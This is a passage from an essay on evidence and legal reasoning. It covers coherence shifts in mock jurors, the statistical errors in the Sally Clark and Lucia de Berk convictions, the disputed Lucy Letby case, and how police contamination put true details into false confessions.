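|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, but wait | 50 | 0.80 | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| Memorise | 125 | 0.77 | 2.18 | 2.67 |
| Explain, await more, or judge later | 166 | 0.32 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

Most of the shift had happened before anyone asked for a verdict, and in the last experiment it was the same size for all three tasks. Twenty-five other students who rated the arguments twice without seeing the case showed no shift, so repetition alone does not cause it. The experiments cannot rule out that students memorising the dispute privately took a side, but they do show that the shift needs neither a formal decision nor the expectation of one. A juror may well be unable to keep an open mind until the end, even when the judge says to.

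Simon and colleagues limit their conclusion to complex and ambiguous cases, and say it might not hold where the evidence clearly favours one side. The first two rows of the table also show that participants who later reached different verdicts already differed somewhat before they read about Quest. So their verdicts partly reflect prior attitudes that grew stronger.

### Theft, murder and assigned verdicts

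Half of the Quest dispute concerned law and policy, on which reasonable people can differ, but a criminal jury has to decide what happened. In *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, Simon, Snow and Read (2004) used a factual case about a theft and found the same shifts in five studies. Stronger or weaker evidence changed how many people decided each way, but the pattern of the shifts stayed the same, as it did under different standards of proof.

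Two of the studies help show whether a verdict affects how people read the evidence. In one, when participants changed their preferred verdict, their reading of the facts changed to match. The Quest data were less clear, since only six students switched and the three who switched to Smith still rated the arguments in Quest's favour. In the other study, the researchers assigned participants a verdict, and this strongly affected how they evaluated the evidence. Because these participants had not reached the verdict by reading the evidence, the verdict must have influenced their evaluation.

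Read, Snow and Simon (2003), in *Constraint Satisfaction Processes in Social Reasoning*, gave 334 people an online case about an employee accused of murdering a security guard. About 36 percent convicted. Those who convicted came to find the incriminating facts more convincing, and those who acquitted came to find them less convincing. Participants answered general questions too, such as whether people usually make accurate identifications of someone they have seen once or twice before. These answers also moved towards the verdict, but less than the answers about the case. In a companion study about whether a dating couple would marry, participants' views of the facts shifted but their general beliefs didn't, so the effect on general beliefs is less dependable.

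Feelings can become part of the same process. In *The Coherence Effect*, Simon, Stenstrom and Read changed participants' emotions towards a person in a case, or their wishes about its outcome, and found that the participants' other judgments changed to fit.

### Mock jurors and public defenders

Carbone (2015), in *It Must Have Been Him*, repeated the basic experiment with 306 mock jurors and a stricter design. He randomised both the order of the evidence and whether a given item pointed towards guilt or innocence, so a peculiarity of the materials is unlikely to have produced the result. The mock jurors' ratings still grew more consistent as the case went on. Their early leanings affected how they read later, ambiguous items, and their prior attitudes towards prosecution and defence predicted the direction of their shifts. They were not aware of how their ratings had changed. Neither asking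 them to justify their decisions nor asking them to play devil's advocate on each item reduced the shifts.

Carbone then studied working public defenders, who represent defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, and found no coherence shifts. Perhaps people who have seen many prosecution cases fail learn to judge each piece of evidence separately. But the result might also reflect something particular to the defenders' role, or the study may have been unable to detect a modest shift. This single negative result is a reason to test other professionals, but it does not show that judges or prosecutors are immune.

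### Standards of proof and stated probabilities

Coherence shifts could make the criminal standard of proof ineffective. If a judge demands more certainty, jurors might shift their reading of the evidence further until they feel certain enough, and convict as often as before. Glöckner and Engel (2013), in *Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?*, tested this with American model jury instructions and found that the stricter instruction did lower the conviction rate.

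They also found that large changes in the probabilities the case materials attached to the evidence, with the facts otherwise the same, did not change conviction rates. Suppose an expert links a fibre to the defendant and says that one person in ten would match by chance. The likelihood ratio is then about 10. If only one person in a thousand would match, the ratio is about 1,000, and the odds of guilt should be a hundred times higher. Both versions fit equally well into a story in which the defendant was there, so a juror who considers only the fit will treat them alike.

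This may have less to do with coherence than with numbers, which many people find hard to use in any setting. A juror might also have good reason to distrust a precise figure from an expert. Either way, a court that relies on a fact-finder's sense of how well the evidence fits can't assume that weak and strong versions of the same evidence will have different effects.

### When rereading the evidence is reasonable

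A careful reasoner should make some of these shifts. If reliable fingerprints place a man at the scene, his alibi witness is probably wrong and should be rated lower than before. Likewise, other evidence of guilt makes it more likely that an eyewitness picked the right man. Read and colleagues acknowledge that standard models of judgment allow for this when items of evidence already depend on one another.

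The reply applies to many of the findings. A man with a record of manipulating companies is more likely to have posted a baseless message, so students could reasonably let Smith's history affect their view of whether the message was true, as well as their view of his motive. Many of the shifts in the theft and murder cases may also be reasonable, because whether the witness saw the defendant depends partly on whether the defendant committed the crime.

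But even a reasonable shift becomes an error if the juror counts it as new support. Suppose the other evidence makes the odds of guilt 3 to 1, and an identification has a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds are now 6 to 1, a probability of about 86 percent. The juror, now fairly convinced, decides that the witness was very good and treats the ratio as 6. That makes the odds 18 to 1, or about 95 percent, although no evidence has been added. The juror has used the other evidence twice, once directly and once through the improved opinion of the witness.

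The reply does not explain other findings. The cause of a bankruptcy doesn't bear on whether the Internet resembles a newspaper. An invented murder case whose answer the participants never learned gave them no reason to revise their opinion of eyewitnesses in general. Being assigned a verdict is not evidence for it either, unless the participants took the assignment as a hint. Sound inference also would not lead participants to misremember their earlier ratings.

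One of the most quoted examples has weak statistical support. Holyoak and Simon suggest that Smith's shady past led students to conclude that the Internet is like a newspaper, which would be a clear case of unreasonable influence. When they compared the two versions of Smith directly, the differences on the analogy and on free speech were in the expected direction but not statistically significant. The differences on truth, cause and regulation were significant, but the students' reasoning on those points may be defensible. The correlations and the assigned verdicts are stronger evidence of unreasonable influence.

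The distinction matters for appeals. Under the American doctrine of harmless error, a court can uphold a conviction despite a flawed item of evidence if it thinks the item did not affect the outcome. Carbone objects that the doctrine treats each item's weight as separate. If a jury heard a false confession and then found a hesitant eyewitness convincing, excluding the confession on appeal does not change the jury's opinion of the eyewitness. An appeal court would have to assess afresh whether the remaining evidence is enough, and its judges have usually read about the confession too. Simon (2004), in *A Third View of the Black Box*, argues more broadly that trial law rests on mistaken ideas about how people reason, which lead to systematic errors.

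## Sally Clark and Lucia de Berk: the probability of competing stories

In 1999 a jury in Chester convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons. The jurors had heard that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. In October 2000 the Court of Appeal judges in London accepted that this figure could not help anyone decide whether the deaths were natural, but they upheld the convictions because they thought the rest of the case was overwhelming. In 2003 the same court heard medical evidence that the jury had never seen, and freed her.

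### Two deaths and an undisclosed test

Christopher Clark died in December 1996, aged eleven weeks, and his brother Harry in January 1998, aged eight weeks. *Clark, R v* (2003), the Court of Appeal judgment that freed their mother, describes how the pathologist Alan Williams first attributed Christopher's death to a lung infection. After finding what he took to be signs of shaking in Harry, he re-examined Christopher's samples and concluded that this death was also unnatural. By the trial, he saw no significant features of the infection he had originally given as the cause.

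The prosecution listed seven similarities between the deaths. The boys were about the same age. Their mother had found each of them in the bedroom, at about 9:30 pm and after a good feed. She had been alone with each, and her husband was either out or about to travel for work. The prosecution also claimed that both bodies showed old and fresh injuries. The Court of Appeal thought that only the injuries could really point to murder, although the seven points together suggest a pattern. Babies are most vulnerable in their first weeks and spend much of that time alone with their mothers. Even the good feed was uncertain, since Harry had vomited and Williams had found no sign of a recent meal.

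The evidence of injury depended heavily on Williams. He had not cut into the marks on Christopher's skin to confirm that they were bruises, and the photographs of a tear inside the baby's lip were too poor for other doctors to verify the injury. Shortly before the trial, a prosecution expert accepted that the apparent bleeding in Harry's retinas almost certainly came from a mistake in preparing the slides.

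Williams also had laboratory results that neither side's lawyers knew about. The results showed the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in several parts of Harry's body, including the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, which is normally sterile. That fluid also contained white blood cells of a kind that can indicate infection. The jurors asked whether there were any blood tests for Harry. Williams returned to the witness box and said some of the blood from the post-mortem would have gone for viral studies, but he didn't mention these results.

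At the 2003 appeal, a pathologist testified that infection had probably killed Harry. A specialist in children's infectious diseases replied that the facts didn't fit anything he had ever seen. The judges found the two equally impressive and did not choose between them, since it was enough that the jury might have decided differently. Without a finding that Harry was murdered, the evidence about Christopher was too weak to support a conviction, so the court quashed both convictions. It summed up Williams's practice as "If I can discount it, nobody else need consider it," but did not think he had acted in bad faith, because he believed that both deaths were unnatural.

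### The two errors in the figure

Roy Meadow, a professor of paediatrics, gave the jury the figure of 1 in 73 million. It came from a study of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the medical name for a cot death, which is a baby's sudden death that doctors cannot explain. The study put the risk at 1 in 8,543 for households like the Clarks', with no smoker, a wage coming in and no young mother with an earlier child. Meadow squared it:

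1/8,543 × 1/8,543 ≈ 1/73,000,000

He said that this would happen by chance about once in a hundred years. He also compared it to backing an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National, a British horse race, and winning four years running. (Four such wins are nearer to 1 in 41 million, though it's unlikely that any juror's vote depended on the difference.)

Squaring is valid only if one cot death leaves the risk to the next baby unchanged. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected that there were very strong reasons to expect otherwise, because unknown genetic or environmental factors may predispose a family to cot deaths. A first death makes it more likely that such a factor is present, and it may also affect the next baby. Clark had taken part with Harry in a national programme that supports parents after a cot death. The Court of Appeal pointed out that this programme would be largely wasted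 effort if Meadow's figure were right.

The figure of 1 in 8,543 was itself uncertain. In *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, written for the appeal, the statistician Philip Dawid made rough assumptions about the study and found that the true rate could be about three times higher. That alone would change 1 in 73 million to about 1 in 9 million. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) adds that the researchers chose the household factors from the same data they used to calculate the risk, which can bias an estimate.

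Dawid thought a different error mattered far more. Even if 1 in 73 million were exactly right, it would be the probability that two babies in such a family both die of SIDS. The jury needed the probability that Clark was innocent given that two babies had died. Confusing these two probabilities is called the prosecutor's fallacy.

To expose the flaw, Dawid applied the same reasoning to murder. England and Wales had 649,489 live births in 1996, and officials later classed 14 of these babies as murder victims in their first year. Squaring 14/649,489 gives about 1 in 2.15 billion. By the logic used against Clark, a double murder would be even easier to rule out than a double cot death. But two babies had died, so something very improbable had happened whichever explanation was true, and the court needed to know how probable each explanation was relative to the others.

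### Comparing two rare explanations

In odds form, with natural death as the only alternative to murder, the comparison is:

odds of murder = (probability of double murder ÷ probability of double natural death) × likelihood ratio of the medical evidence

Published figures for the part in brackets are rough, but they all favour natural death.

| | Natural death | Killing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
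| One baby, average family | 1 in 1,303 | 1 in 21,700 | 17 to 1 |
| Two babies, squaring each rate | 1 in 73 million | 1 in 2.15 billion | 29 to 1 |
| Two babies, counting actual families | 18 families | 2 families | 9 to 1 |

The homicide rate in the top row comes from Cosmos' *Meadows law and bad statistics* and is about twice the rate that Dawid used. The middle row contains Meadow's mistake on both sides. The bottom row, which avoids it, comes from a follow-up of families in the support programme, described in Newswise's *Repeated unexpected infant deaths most likely to be from natural causes*. The researchers found 18 families with two SIDS deaths and two with probable double homicides. Twenty families is a small sample, and the researchers could not be certain of the true causes of death, so a well-hidden killing could be among the 18.

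Nobody knows exactly how much a first cot death raises the risk of another. The mathematics magazine *Plus* reports the mathematician Ray Hill's estimate of 10 to 22 times, and puts the chance of a double cot death at around 1 in 130,000 for an average family. Papers from Australia's Folbigg Inquiry, which examined a mother's convictions over the deaths of her four children, give Hill's estimate as five to ten times. Even a tenfold increase would change Meadow's figure for a low-risk family to about 1 in 7 million.

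Some pathologists have gone further than Meadow and treated a rare event as impossible. An editor's note to Hill's *Multiple sudden infant deaths* quotes two Americans who wrote that a third cot death with the same mother is not possible and that such a death is homicide. Newswise describes a follow-up that included one family with three SIDS deaths and one with three killings.

The philosopher Neven Sesardic objects in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?* that the statisticians' choice between SIDS and murder does not match the debate at Clark's trial. His objection is fair, since most of the doctors who testified agreed that these were not typical SIDS deaths, and several would have recorded the cause as unascertained. Medical evidence could also outweigh starting odds of 9 to 1 against murder. If the findings were five times as probable after murder as after natural death, the odds of murder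 would be 5 to 9, a probability of 36 percent. If they were a hundred times as probable, the probability would be 92 percent. Which figure is more reasonable depends largely on how far one trusts Williams.

### Lucia de Berk and the chain of deaths

In Clark's case, the finding that one child was murdered supported the finding that the other was too. Dutch courts reasoned the same way about more deaths when they convicted Lucia de Berk, a nurse at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague. In 2003 a court sentenced her to life imprisonment for four murders and three attempted murders. In 2004 an appeal court raised the number of murders to seven.

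The appeal court held that toxicology proved two poisonings. One victim was a baby who died in September 2001, supposedly from the heart drug digoxin. The court then accepted weaker evidence for other patients: a death or collapse was unexpected, doctors had no natural explanation for it, and de Berk had been present.

Treating one poisoning as evidence of others is reasonable up to a point, because a nurse who has poisoned one patient is much more likely than other nurses to have poisoned another. But suppose a later death is 70 percent likely to be murder if she poisoned the baby, and 2 percent likely if she didn't. A court that treats the poisoning as certain will use the 70 percent figure. If the poisoning is only 80 percent likely, the probability that the later death was murder should be 56 percent. If a better test lowers the probability of poisoning to 10 percent, the probability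 that the later death was murder drops to 9 percent, as it does for every other death that depended on the poisoning in the same way. In de Berk's case, a more specific test measured much less digoxin, and experts later concluded that the baby could have died naturally.

De Berk's diary seemed to supply a motive. On the day an elderly patient died, she wrote that she had given in to her compulsion. The court took this to mean a compulsion to kill, while de Berk said she meant reading tarot cards. The entry fits the murder story well, but its likelihood ratio also depends on how often an innocent nurse with an embarrassing habit would write such a thing, which could be quite often.

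At Lucia de Berk's first trial, the statistician Henk Elffers calculated a 1 in 342 million probability that a nurse would be on duty at so many incidents by coincidence. At the children's hospital, all eight incidents had occurred during de Berk's 142 shifts, out of 1,029 on the ward. Elffers corrected for the number of nurses there, then multiplied the result by the results for two wards at another hospital. The product shrinks with each ward added, so nurses who change wards look more suspicious. If a nurse worked on twenty wards, and on each one half of all nurses would see at least as many incidents as she did, her record would be ordinary, but the product would be about 1 in a million. The statisticians Richard Gill and Piet Groeneboom allowed for ordinary differences in how many incidents nurses encounter and put the probability of coincidence at about 1 in 25.

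Both calculations assume that the list of incidents is reliable. If staff are more likely to call a death suspicious because a particular nurse was there, the list will match her shifts whether or not she did anything. The science writer Ben Goldacre pointed out that the ward had seven deaths in the three years before de Berk arrived and six in the three years she worked there. Neither 1 in 342 million nor 1 in 25 is the probability that she was innocent, because nurses who murder their patients are very rare too.

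The appeal court said its verdict against Lucia de Berk did not rest on a statistical calculation, so discrediting the statistics was not enough to free her. The philosopher of science Ton Derksen and his sister, the doctor Metta de Noo, spent years challenging the medical evidence as well. The Dutch Supreme Court reopened the case in 2008. On 14 April 2010, a court in Arnhem acquitted de Berk of all the killings, as the prosecution had requested.

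### When agreement supports truth

If several doctors say that a death was murder, their agreement may or may not add much. Take starting odds of 1 to 9 for murder, as in the count of families above, and suppose that a doctor is four times as likely to report suspicious injuries after a murder as after a natural death. (The 4 is invented.) Then:

- one report: 1/9 × 4 = 4/9, a probability of 31 percent
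- two independent reports: 1/9 × 4 × 4 = 16/9, a probability of 64 percent
- a second report that copies the first: 1/9 × 4 × 1 = 4/9, still 31 percent

The copied report has a likelihood ratio of 1 because it will agree with the first report whether or not there was a murder. Most real reports are only partly independent of each other. The prosecution's experts in Clark's case formed their own opinions, but they worked partly from Williams's slides, photographs and descriptions. Experts can also make the same mistake as each other because they know what result investigators expect.

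Independence is not enough either. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects and two witnesses who have never met. Each witness names the culprit half the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If one witness names a man, the probability that he is guilty rises from 10 to 50 percent, and if both name him, it rises to 90 percent. Their agreement is strong evidence because two mistaken witnesses would seldom choose the same wrong man. But if both witnesses always guess at random, the probability stays at 10 percent even when they agree.

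In *Against Coherence* (2005), the Swedish philosopher Erik Olsson concludes that agreement between reports supports their truth only if the reports are at least partly independent and each has some credibility of its own. He shows that even then, no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of reports is the more probable, other things being equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann similarly argue in *Why There Cannot Be a Single Probabilistic Measure of Coherence* (2005) that no single measure can rank all sets of information by coherence, because which set gains more from being coherent can depend on how reliable the sources are.

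A coherent story also contains many claims, and all of them have to be true for the whole story to be true. In the invented bakery case, the prosecutor's story has five elements: the bookkeeper needed money, decided to steal, used her key, took the cash and paid her lender with it. If each is 90 percent probable given the earlier ones, the whole story has a probability of

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

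A sixth element, such as a plan she made on Friday, might make the story more complete and more convincing. If it too is 90 percent probable, it lowers the probability of the whole story from 59 to 53 percent. A prosecutor can be wrong about the motive and right about the theft, so the remaining 41 or 47 percent is not the probability that she is innocent. The court has to judge how probable the legally required elements are, and the rest of the story can make that harder.

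### Coherence as a standard of proof

Some legal scholars still think coherence, used carefully, is the right test for a court. Two of them, the Americans Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, call their theory relative plausibility. In a civil case, the fact-finder accepts the more plausible of the explanations offered. A criminal conviction requires a plausible explanation of guilt and no plausible explanation of innocence. Jurors already do something close to this. Comparing whole stories also keeps a true story from failing merely because it has many parts, since the rival story has many parts too.

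The main objection to Allen and Pardo's theory is that it doesn't say how to measure plausibility. Dahlman and Mackor (2019), in *Coherence and probability in legal evidence*, note that coherence plays a role in it but that Allen and Pardo do not analyse the concept precisely. Two natural deaths can hardly have seemed plausible to jurors who had just heard "1 in 73 million".

Amaya (2013), in *Coherence, Evidence, and Legal Proof*, sets the stricter condition that a belief about the disputed events is justified only if a responsible fact-finder might hold it because of its coherence. Her theory of optimal coherence builds on constraint satisfaction, the process behind Holyoak and Simon's network, but gives hypotheses consistent with innocence some acceptability from the start. The main objection, which philosophers call the bad lot, is that if fact-finders don't consider the true explanation,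 the most coherent one they do consider is false. Amaya replies that a responsible fact-finder must look for alternatives. The jurors at Clark's trial did so when they asked about Harry's blood tests, but they didn't get the results.

Christian Dahlman argues that probability can express everything that coherence does, and more exactly. On this view two beliefs cohere if each makes the other more probable. One proposed measure, by the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji, is

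P(A and B) ÷ [P(A) × P(B)]

A result of 1 means that A and B are independent, as Meadow assumed the two deaths were. The measure also shows that a coherent pair of claims can be improbable. If two claims each have a 1 percent chance of being true, and are either both true or both false, the result is 0.01 ÷ 0.0001 = 100, even though the chance that both are true is only 1 percent.

Mark Siebel, another philosopher, objects that probability leaves out explanation. In his example, Susan swallows a pound of arsenic to kill herself, but a bus kills her before the poison does. The arsenic made her death more probable without explaining it. Dahlman and Mackor reply that only coherence, not explanation, is supposed to reduce to probability, and that the arsenic no longer makes her death any more probable once the bus is taken into account. That answers the example, but in practice Bayes' rule still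 doesn't generate the explanations a court should compare or supply the starting odds. Mackor therefore still sees a use for stories, with probability as a check on them. This seems the better position for courts, since demanding numbers can also lead to a figure like Meadow's.

### Lucy Letby: a disputed case

Lucy Letby worked as a nurse on the neonatal unit of the Countess of Chester Hospital in England. Juries convicted her in 2023 and 2024 of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others, and she is serving fifteen whole-life terms. She maintains that she is innocent.

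According to the prosecution, Letby repeatedly attacked babies in her care, and her shifts matched their collapses. Peter Hindmarsh, whom the prosecution presented as the leading expert on insulin in such cases, said that, in his opinion, someone had poisoned two of the babies with it. Police also found handwritten notes at her home, including one with the words "I AM EVIL I DID THIS", which prosecutors called an admission. On their account, the shifts, the medical findings and the notes all implicated Letby.

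Lucy Letby's defence said that the notes expressed the anguish of a nurse who had lost the job she loved and was under suspicion. Hughes points out in *What if Lucy Letby is innocent?* that they also contain the words "I haven't done anything wrong". An international panel of neonatal experts re-examined the medical records after the verdicts and found no evidence of murder. It said natural causes or poor care could explain every case. Statisticians have questioned the use of the shift data. Letby's presence at the suspicious collapses is strong evidence against her if doctors identified them without regard to who was on duty, but much weaker evidence if her presence influenced the selection. In *RSS publishes report on dealing with uncertainty in medical “murder” cases*, the Royal Statistical Society urges both sides in such trials to consult professional statisticians.

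The dispute now includes what the defence knew about Hindmarsh. IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* cites a Guardian report that Hindmarsh's hospital trust stopped him treating patients in March 2023, during the first trial, because of concerns about risks to children. The next month, a tribunal decided not to suspend him but ordered that his clinical work be supervised. Letby's lawyers say the defence should have been told. The Crown Prosecution Service says nobody informed it of the later developments.

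The Court of Appeal has twice refused Letby permission to appeal. As of October 2026, her convictions stand and her application is with the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which sent Clark's case back to the court. To refer Letby's case, the commission would have to find a real possibility that the court would not uphold the convictions.

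## Jeffrey Deskovic and Sture Bergwall: false confessions with true details

In 1923 the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called false confessions "scarcely conceivable". DNA testing has since cleared many people who confessed to rapes and murders. These innocent people had described the crimes accurately, including facts that the police had kept from the public. They had usually learned those facts from the police. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the passing of crime details to a suspect, who then appears to have known them independently.

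### Jeffrey Deskovic and the Gatorade bottle

In November 1989 someone raped and murdered a fifteen-year-old girl in Peekskill, New York. Jeffrey Deskovic, a classmate, attended her wake and was eager to help solve the crime. *The Substance of False Confessions* (Garrett, 2010) follows his case through the trial transcript and a later official inquiry.

Detectives spoke to Deskovic many times and questioned him for hours over several sessions. They taped one session, but kept switching the recorder on and off and recorded only 35 minutes. According to the police, he drew an accurate diagram of three crime scenes whose details were not public. He never said that he had raped or killed the girl, but he reportedly said that she had suffered a blow to the temple, that he had torn her clothes, and that he had covered her mouth with his hand, perhaps for "a little too long". By the end of his last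 statement he was curled up and crying uncontrollably. The police said he told them in that statement that he had hit her with a Gatorade bottle that was lying on the path. They testified that they searched the scene the next day and found a Gatorade bottle cap.

Before the trial, FBI DNA testing showed that the semen from the victim's body was not Deskovic's. The prosecutor suggested to the jury that the girl might have had a boyfriend, though neither side had looked for one. The prosecutor relied instead on what Deskovic knew about the crime. The prosecutor told the jurors that the detectives had kept their findings secret from everyone they interviewed, including Deskovic, so that a suspect who revealed "intimate details that only the true killer would know" could not later claim that the police had fed them to him. The jury convicted Deskovic, who was seventeen.

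Deskovic served more than fifteen years. In 2006 new DNA tests excluded him again, and this time they matched Steven Cunningham, who confessed and pleaded guilty. Cunningham was already in prison for another murder, which he had committed in 1993 while Deskovic was serving his sentence. Such further crimes are common. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 109 culprits who had escaped arrest while innocent people were convicted in their place. All but seven committed further offences, including 43 homicides.

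According to the official inquiry, either the police told Deskovic the secret details, deliberately or not, or their questions at the high school and elsewhere had spread the facts around town. Garrett thinks the first explanation is far more likely because the details were so specific. In 2014 a federal jury found that an investigator who took part in the last interrogation had coerced and fabricated the confession, and it awarded Deskovic more than $40 million.

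### How the details get in

Police have good reason to avoid contamination, since a suspect who has heard the facts can no longer be tested on them. In the leading American manual, Fred Inbau and John Reid tell investigators to hold back key facts and ask open questions such as "What happened next?" But an innocent person who has given in and said "I did it" cannot answer that question. An investigator who is sure of the suspect's guilt may take the silence for forgetfulness or evasion and start supplying the details.

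Interrogators often supply true details through leading questions. Detectives in Virginia taped part of their interrogation of David Vasquez, who received a pardon in January 1989. They asked him what he had used to tie the victim's hands. He suggested ropes, then his belt. One detective mentioned the sunroom and the Venetian blinds, and asked whether he remembered cutting the cords. When they asked how he had killed her, Vasquez said that he had stabbed her. The detective slammed his hand on the table and shouted that he had hanged her, and Vasquez replied, "Okay, so I hung her."

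Police can also give suspects details of a crime through photographs and documents. Chris Ochoa, who confessed to a murder in Texas, said that whenever he got a detail wrong, detectives stopped the tape, showed him pictures of the scene and the autopsy or told him the answer, and then resumed recording. In Beatrice, Nebraska, the police showed Ada JoAnn Taylor a video of the crime scene and gave her other suspects' statements to read. She later said under oath that she could hardly separate what she remembered from what the police had suggested.

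The police also took 14 of the 38 people whose records Garrett studied to the crime scene. Earl Washington, a Virginia farmhand with an intellectual disability, did not recognise the victim's building when officers drove him past it several times. When they asked him to point out her apartment, he pointed to the opposite end of the complex. An officer then pointed to the right one and asked if that was it, and Washington said yes. A report that he had "identified the apartment" would be accurate in a sense, but it would leave out his wrong answer and the officer's prompt.

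Investigators correct mistakes in the written statement too. Marcellius Bradford, a Chicago teenager, said that another boy had hit the victim with a brick. But the police had found a piece of concrete, and a second teenager, Calvin Ollins, had signed a statement that mentioned concrete two hours earlier. A prosecutor asked Bradford whether the brick was a piece of concrete from the ground, and he said yes. Each "brick" in his typed statement became "concrete", and he put his initials beside the changes. The two confessions now agreed with each other and with the physical evidence, but Bradford's agreement was no more independent than that of a doctor who copies a colleague's report. (At the trial he said "brick" again, and a lawyer had to correct him again.)

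By the time a suspect gives the final statement, he may have gone over the story often enough to tell it without help. Of the 38 cases, 22 had recordings, all of them partial. On one tape, Bruce Godschalk of Pennsylvania says, apparently unprompted, that he entered a victim's apartment through a kitchen window with a screen on it. But the detective testified that before the recording, Godschalk had said only that he came in through the window, and the detective had then asked about a screen.

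The apartment had no kitchen window. Mistakes like this can help show where a detail came from. According to Washington's typed confession, he removed the victim's halter top. She had been wearing a sundress, but an early police report had mistakenly described a halter top. A man remembering the crime would have had no particular reason to make the same mistake.

Officers then testify that the suspect volunteered everything, and some of them believe it. James Trainum, an American detective, has described how he and his colleagues showed a suspect their evidence to convince her that the case was strong. She later repeated the details to them. They realised they had supplied those details only because, against their usual practice, they had videotaped the interrogation. An officer may also not know what a colleague has told the suspect. The sergeant who questioned Dennis Brown in Louisiana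 testified that he hadn't known the colour of the victim's couch. This was meant to show that he couldn't have told Brown, but another officer might have.

At least one such denial was dishonest. Almost ten years after Washington's conviction, one of his interrogators told a state lawyer that he or his partner must have been the first to mention a shirt from the scene that had been crucial at the trial. In 2006 a federal jury found that this interrogator had fabricated the confession of Washington, who had once come within nine days of execution.

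### What a true detail is worth

A confession can also explain why the person acted as they did, which jurors usually have to infer from other evidence. In Pennington and Hastie's experiments, for example, jurors had to guess why Johnson went back to the bar. In 2013 the psychologists Sara Appleby, Lisa Hasel and Saul Kassin analysed twenty known false confessions and found that most included vivid details of what the person had supposedly seen and heard, and many gave motives or apologies. Such a confession is a complete first-person story from someone who seems to have nothing to gain by telling it.

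True details make a confession seem believable. Lawyers use the term "inside knowledge" for details that supposedly only the culprit could know. At Godschalk's trial, the prosecutor argued that Godschalk could not possibly have guessed so many of them. That was correct, but he could have learned them without committing the crime.

Suppose that a guilty suspect always gets a certain detail right, and that an innocent one guesses it right one time in fifty. If nobody disclosed the detail, it has a likelihood ratio of 50, and two such details together have a ratio of 2,500. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an interrogator disclosed the details. The ratios become:

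- one detail: 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/50) = 4.6
- two details: 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/2,500) = 5.0

The ratio never rises above 5, however many details the suspect adds, because an innocent suspect who has been told the facts can repeat ten as easily as two. If it is certain that the suspect was told them, the ratio is 1 and the details prove nothing. A court that doesn't know where the details came from therefore can't compensate by counting them, though jurors may well find the tenth detail more impressive than the second.

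A better test is whether the suspect can lead the police to something they did not already have, such as a hidden weapon. Inbau and Reid call this independent corroboration, and the bottle cap in Deskovic's case looked like an example. But the only evidence that the police found the cap after he mentioned the bottle was the officers' own testimony. Even if they had the order right, the cap would not have been strong evidence, because a cap from a popular drink can end up beside a path for many reasons.

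### Three sets of DNA exonerations

Garrett's 2010 study covers the first 250 people whom DNA tests exonerated in the United States after conviction. Forty of them had confessed falsely, and Garrett obtained trial or pretrial records for 38. In 36 of these cases, the police reported that the suspect had given specific details of the crime. In 27 cases, detectives stressed that these details were not public or that other evidence corroborated them. One of the two exceptions was Freddie Peacock, a man with a mental disability, who could say only that he had raped a girl. The court still convicted him, so a false confession can lead to a conviction without contamination.

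Garrett (2015), in *Contaminated Confessions Revisited*, added 26 people exonerated over the following five years and found supposed inside knowledge in 62 of the 66 confessions. DNA tests had already excluded 19 of the 66 people when they were convicted, eight from the first forty and eleven from the new 26. Prosecutors dealt with the DNA in various ways, sometimes by changing their theory of the crime, but this worked only because judges and jurors still believed the confessions. "We have got a 22 page confession, and that is enough for me," said the judge who convicted Terrill Swift, a Chicago teenager whom DNA had excluded.

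Apparently only one of the 66 interrogations was recorded in full. The suspect, Johnny Williams, was also one of the four suspects whose confessions contained no inside knowledge. After officers falsely told him that his DNA matched, he said "I guess I did it," but couldn't describe what he had done. One case can't establish that recording prevents contamination, but a complete recording at least lets a court check who mentioned a detail first.

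*Confession Contamination and DNA Exonerations, 1989-2025* (Garrett, 2026) updates the analysis. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice, which published it, counts more than 100 cases with false confessions among 455 DNA exonerations. Nearly all of these confessions included details that prosecutors had said came from the real culprit's knowledge of the crime. The Innocence Project had already counted 102 cases by July 2018, but its figure includes people implicated by a codefendant's false confession, so the two totals may not be comparable.

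Garrett makes clear that such cases cannot show how often people confess falsely and are not typical even of false confessions. Most involve a rape by a stranger, the kind of crime that DNA is best able to resolve. Most people who confess plead guilty, but only 18 of the 66 did. All of these confessions had also held up in court until the DNA results came in. Vague or obviously coerced confessions are more likely to fail early, so convincing details are probably less common among false confessions in general.

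True confessions don't provide a useful comparison group. If a guilty man gives an accurate account after hours of leading questions, nobody can tell which details he remembered and which he picked up from the questions. Contamination may be common in true confessions too. Contamination makes the details useless as proof of guilt, but it isn't evidence of innocence.

### Whether jurors discount a coerced confession

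A coerced confession can sway jurors, even though they ought to give it less weight, and perhaps none, when they learn that the police threatened the suspect. In Saul Kassin and Holly Sukel's *Coerced Confessions and the Jury* (1997), mock jurors read a murder trial in which the defendant had confessed readily, confessed under heavy pressure, or not confessed at all. Those who read about the pressure recognised that the confession was involuntary and said that it hadn't influenced them, but they convicted more often than those who read of no confession, even when the judge had ruled the confession inadmissible.

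Professional judges seem to have the same difficulty. In 2012 Brian Wallace and Kassin gave 132 American judges a similar case. The judges were more critical of a high-pressure confession than of a low-pressure one, but even the high-pressure confession made them more likely to vote guilty than no confession did. They read only a written summary, and a judge who spent days on the case might think about it more carefully. But in the real cases Garrett studied, judges found all 26 of the newer confessions voluntary, although one of them first ruled the other way and changed his mind after a second hearing.

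Mock jurors did better in some later experiments. Skye Woestehoff and Christian Meissner reported in 2016 that their participants took account of high-pressure tactics when judging a disputed confession. Publicity about exonerations may have made people more sceptical than they were in 1997, or the study materials may have made the pressure easier to notice. But jurors who discount a coerced confession, convicting less often than they would after a voluntary one, can still convict more often than they would have without any confession.

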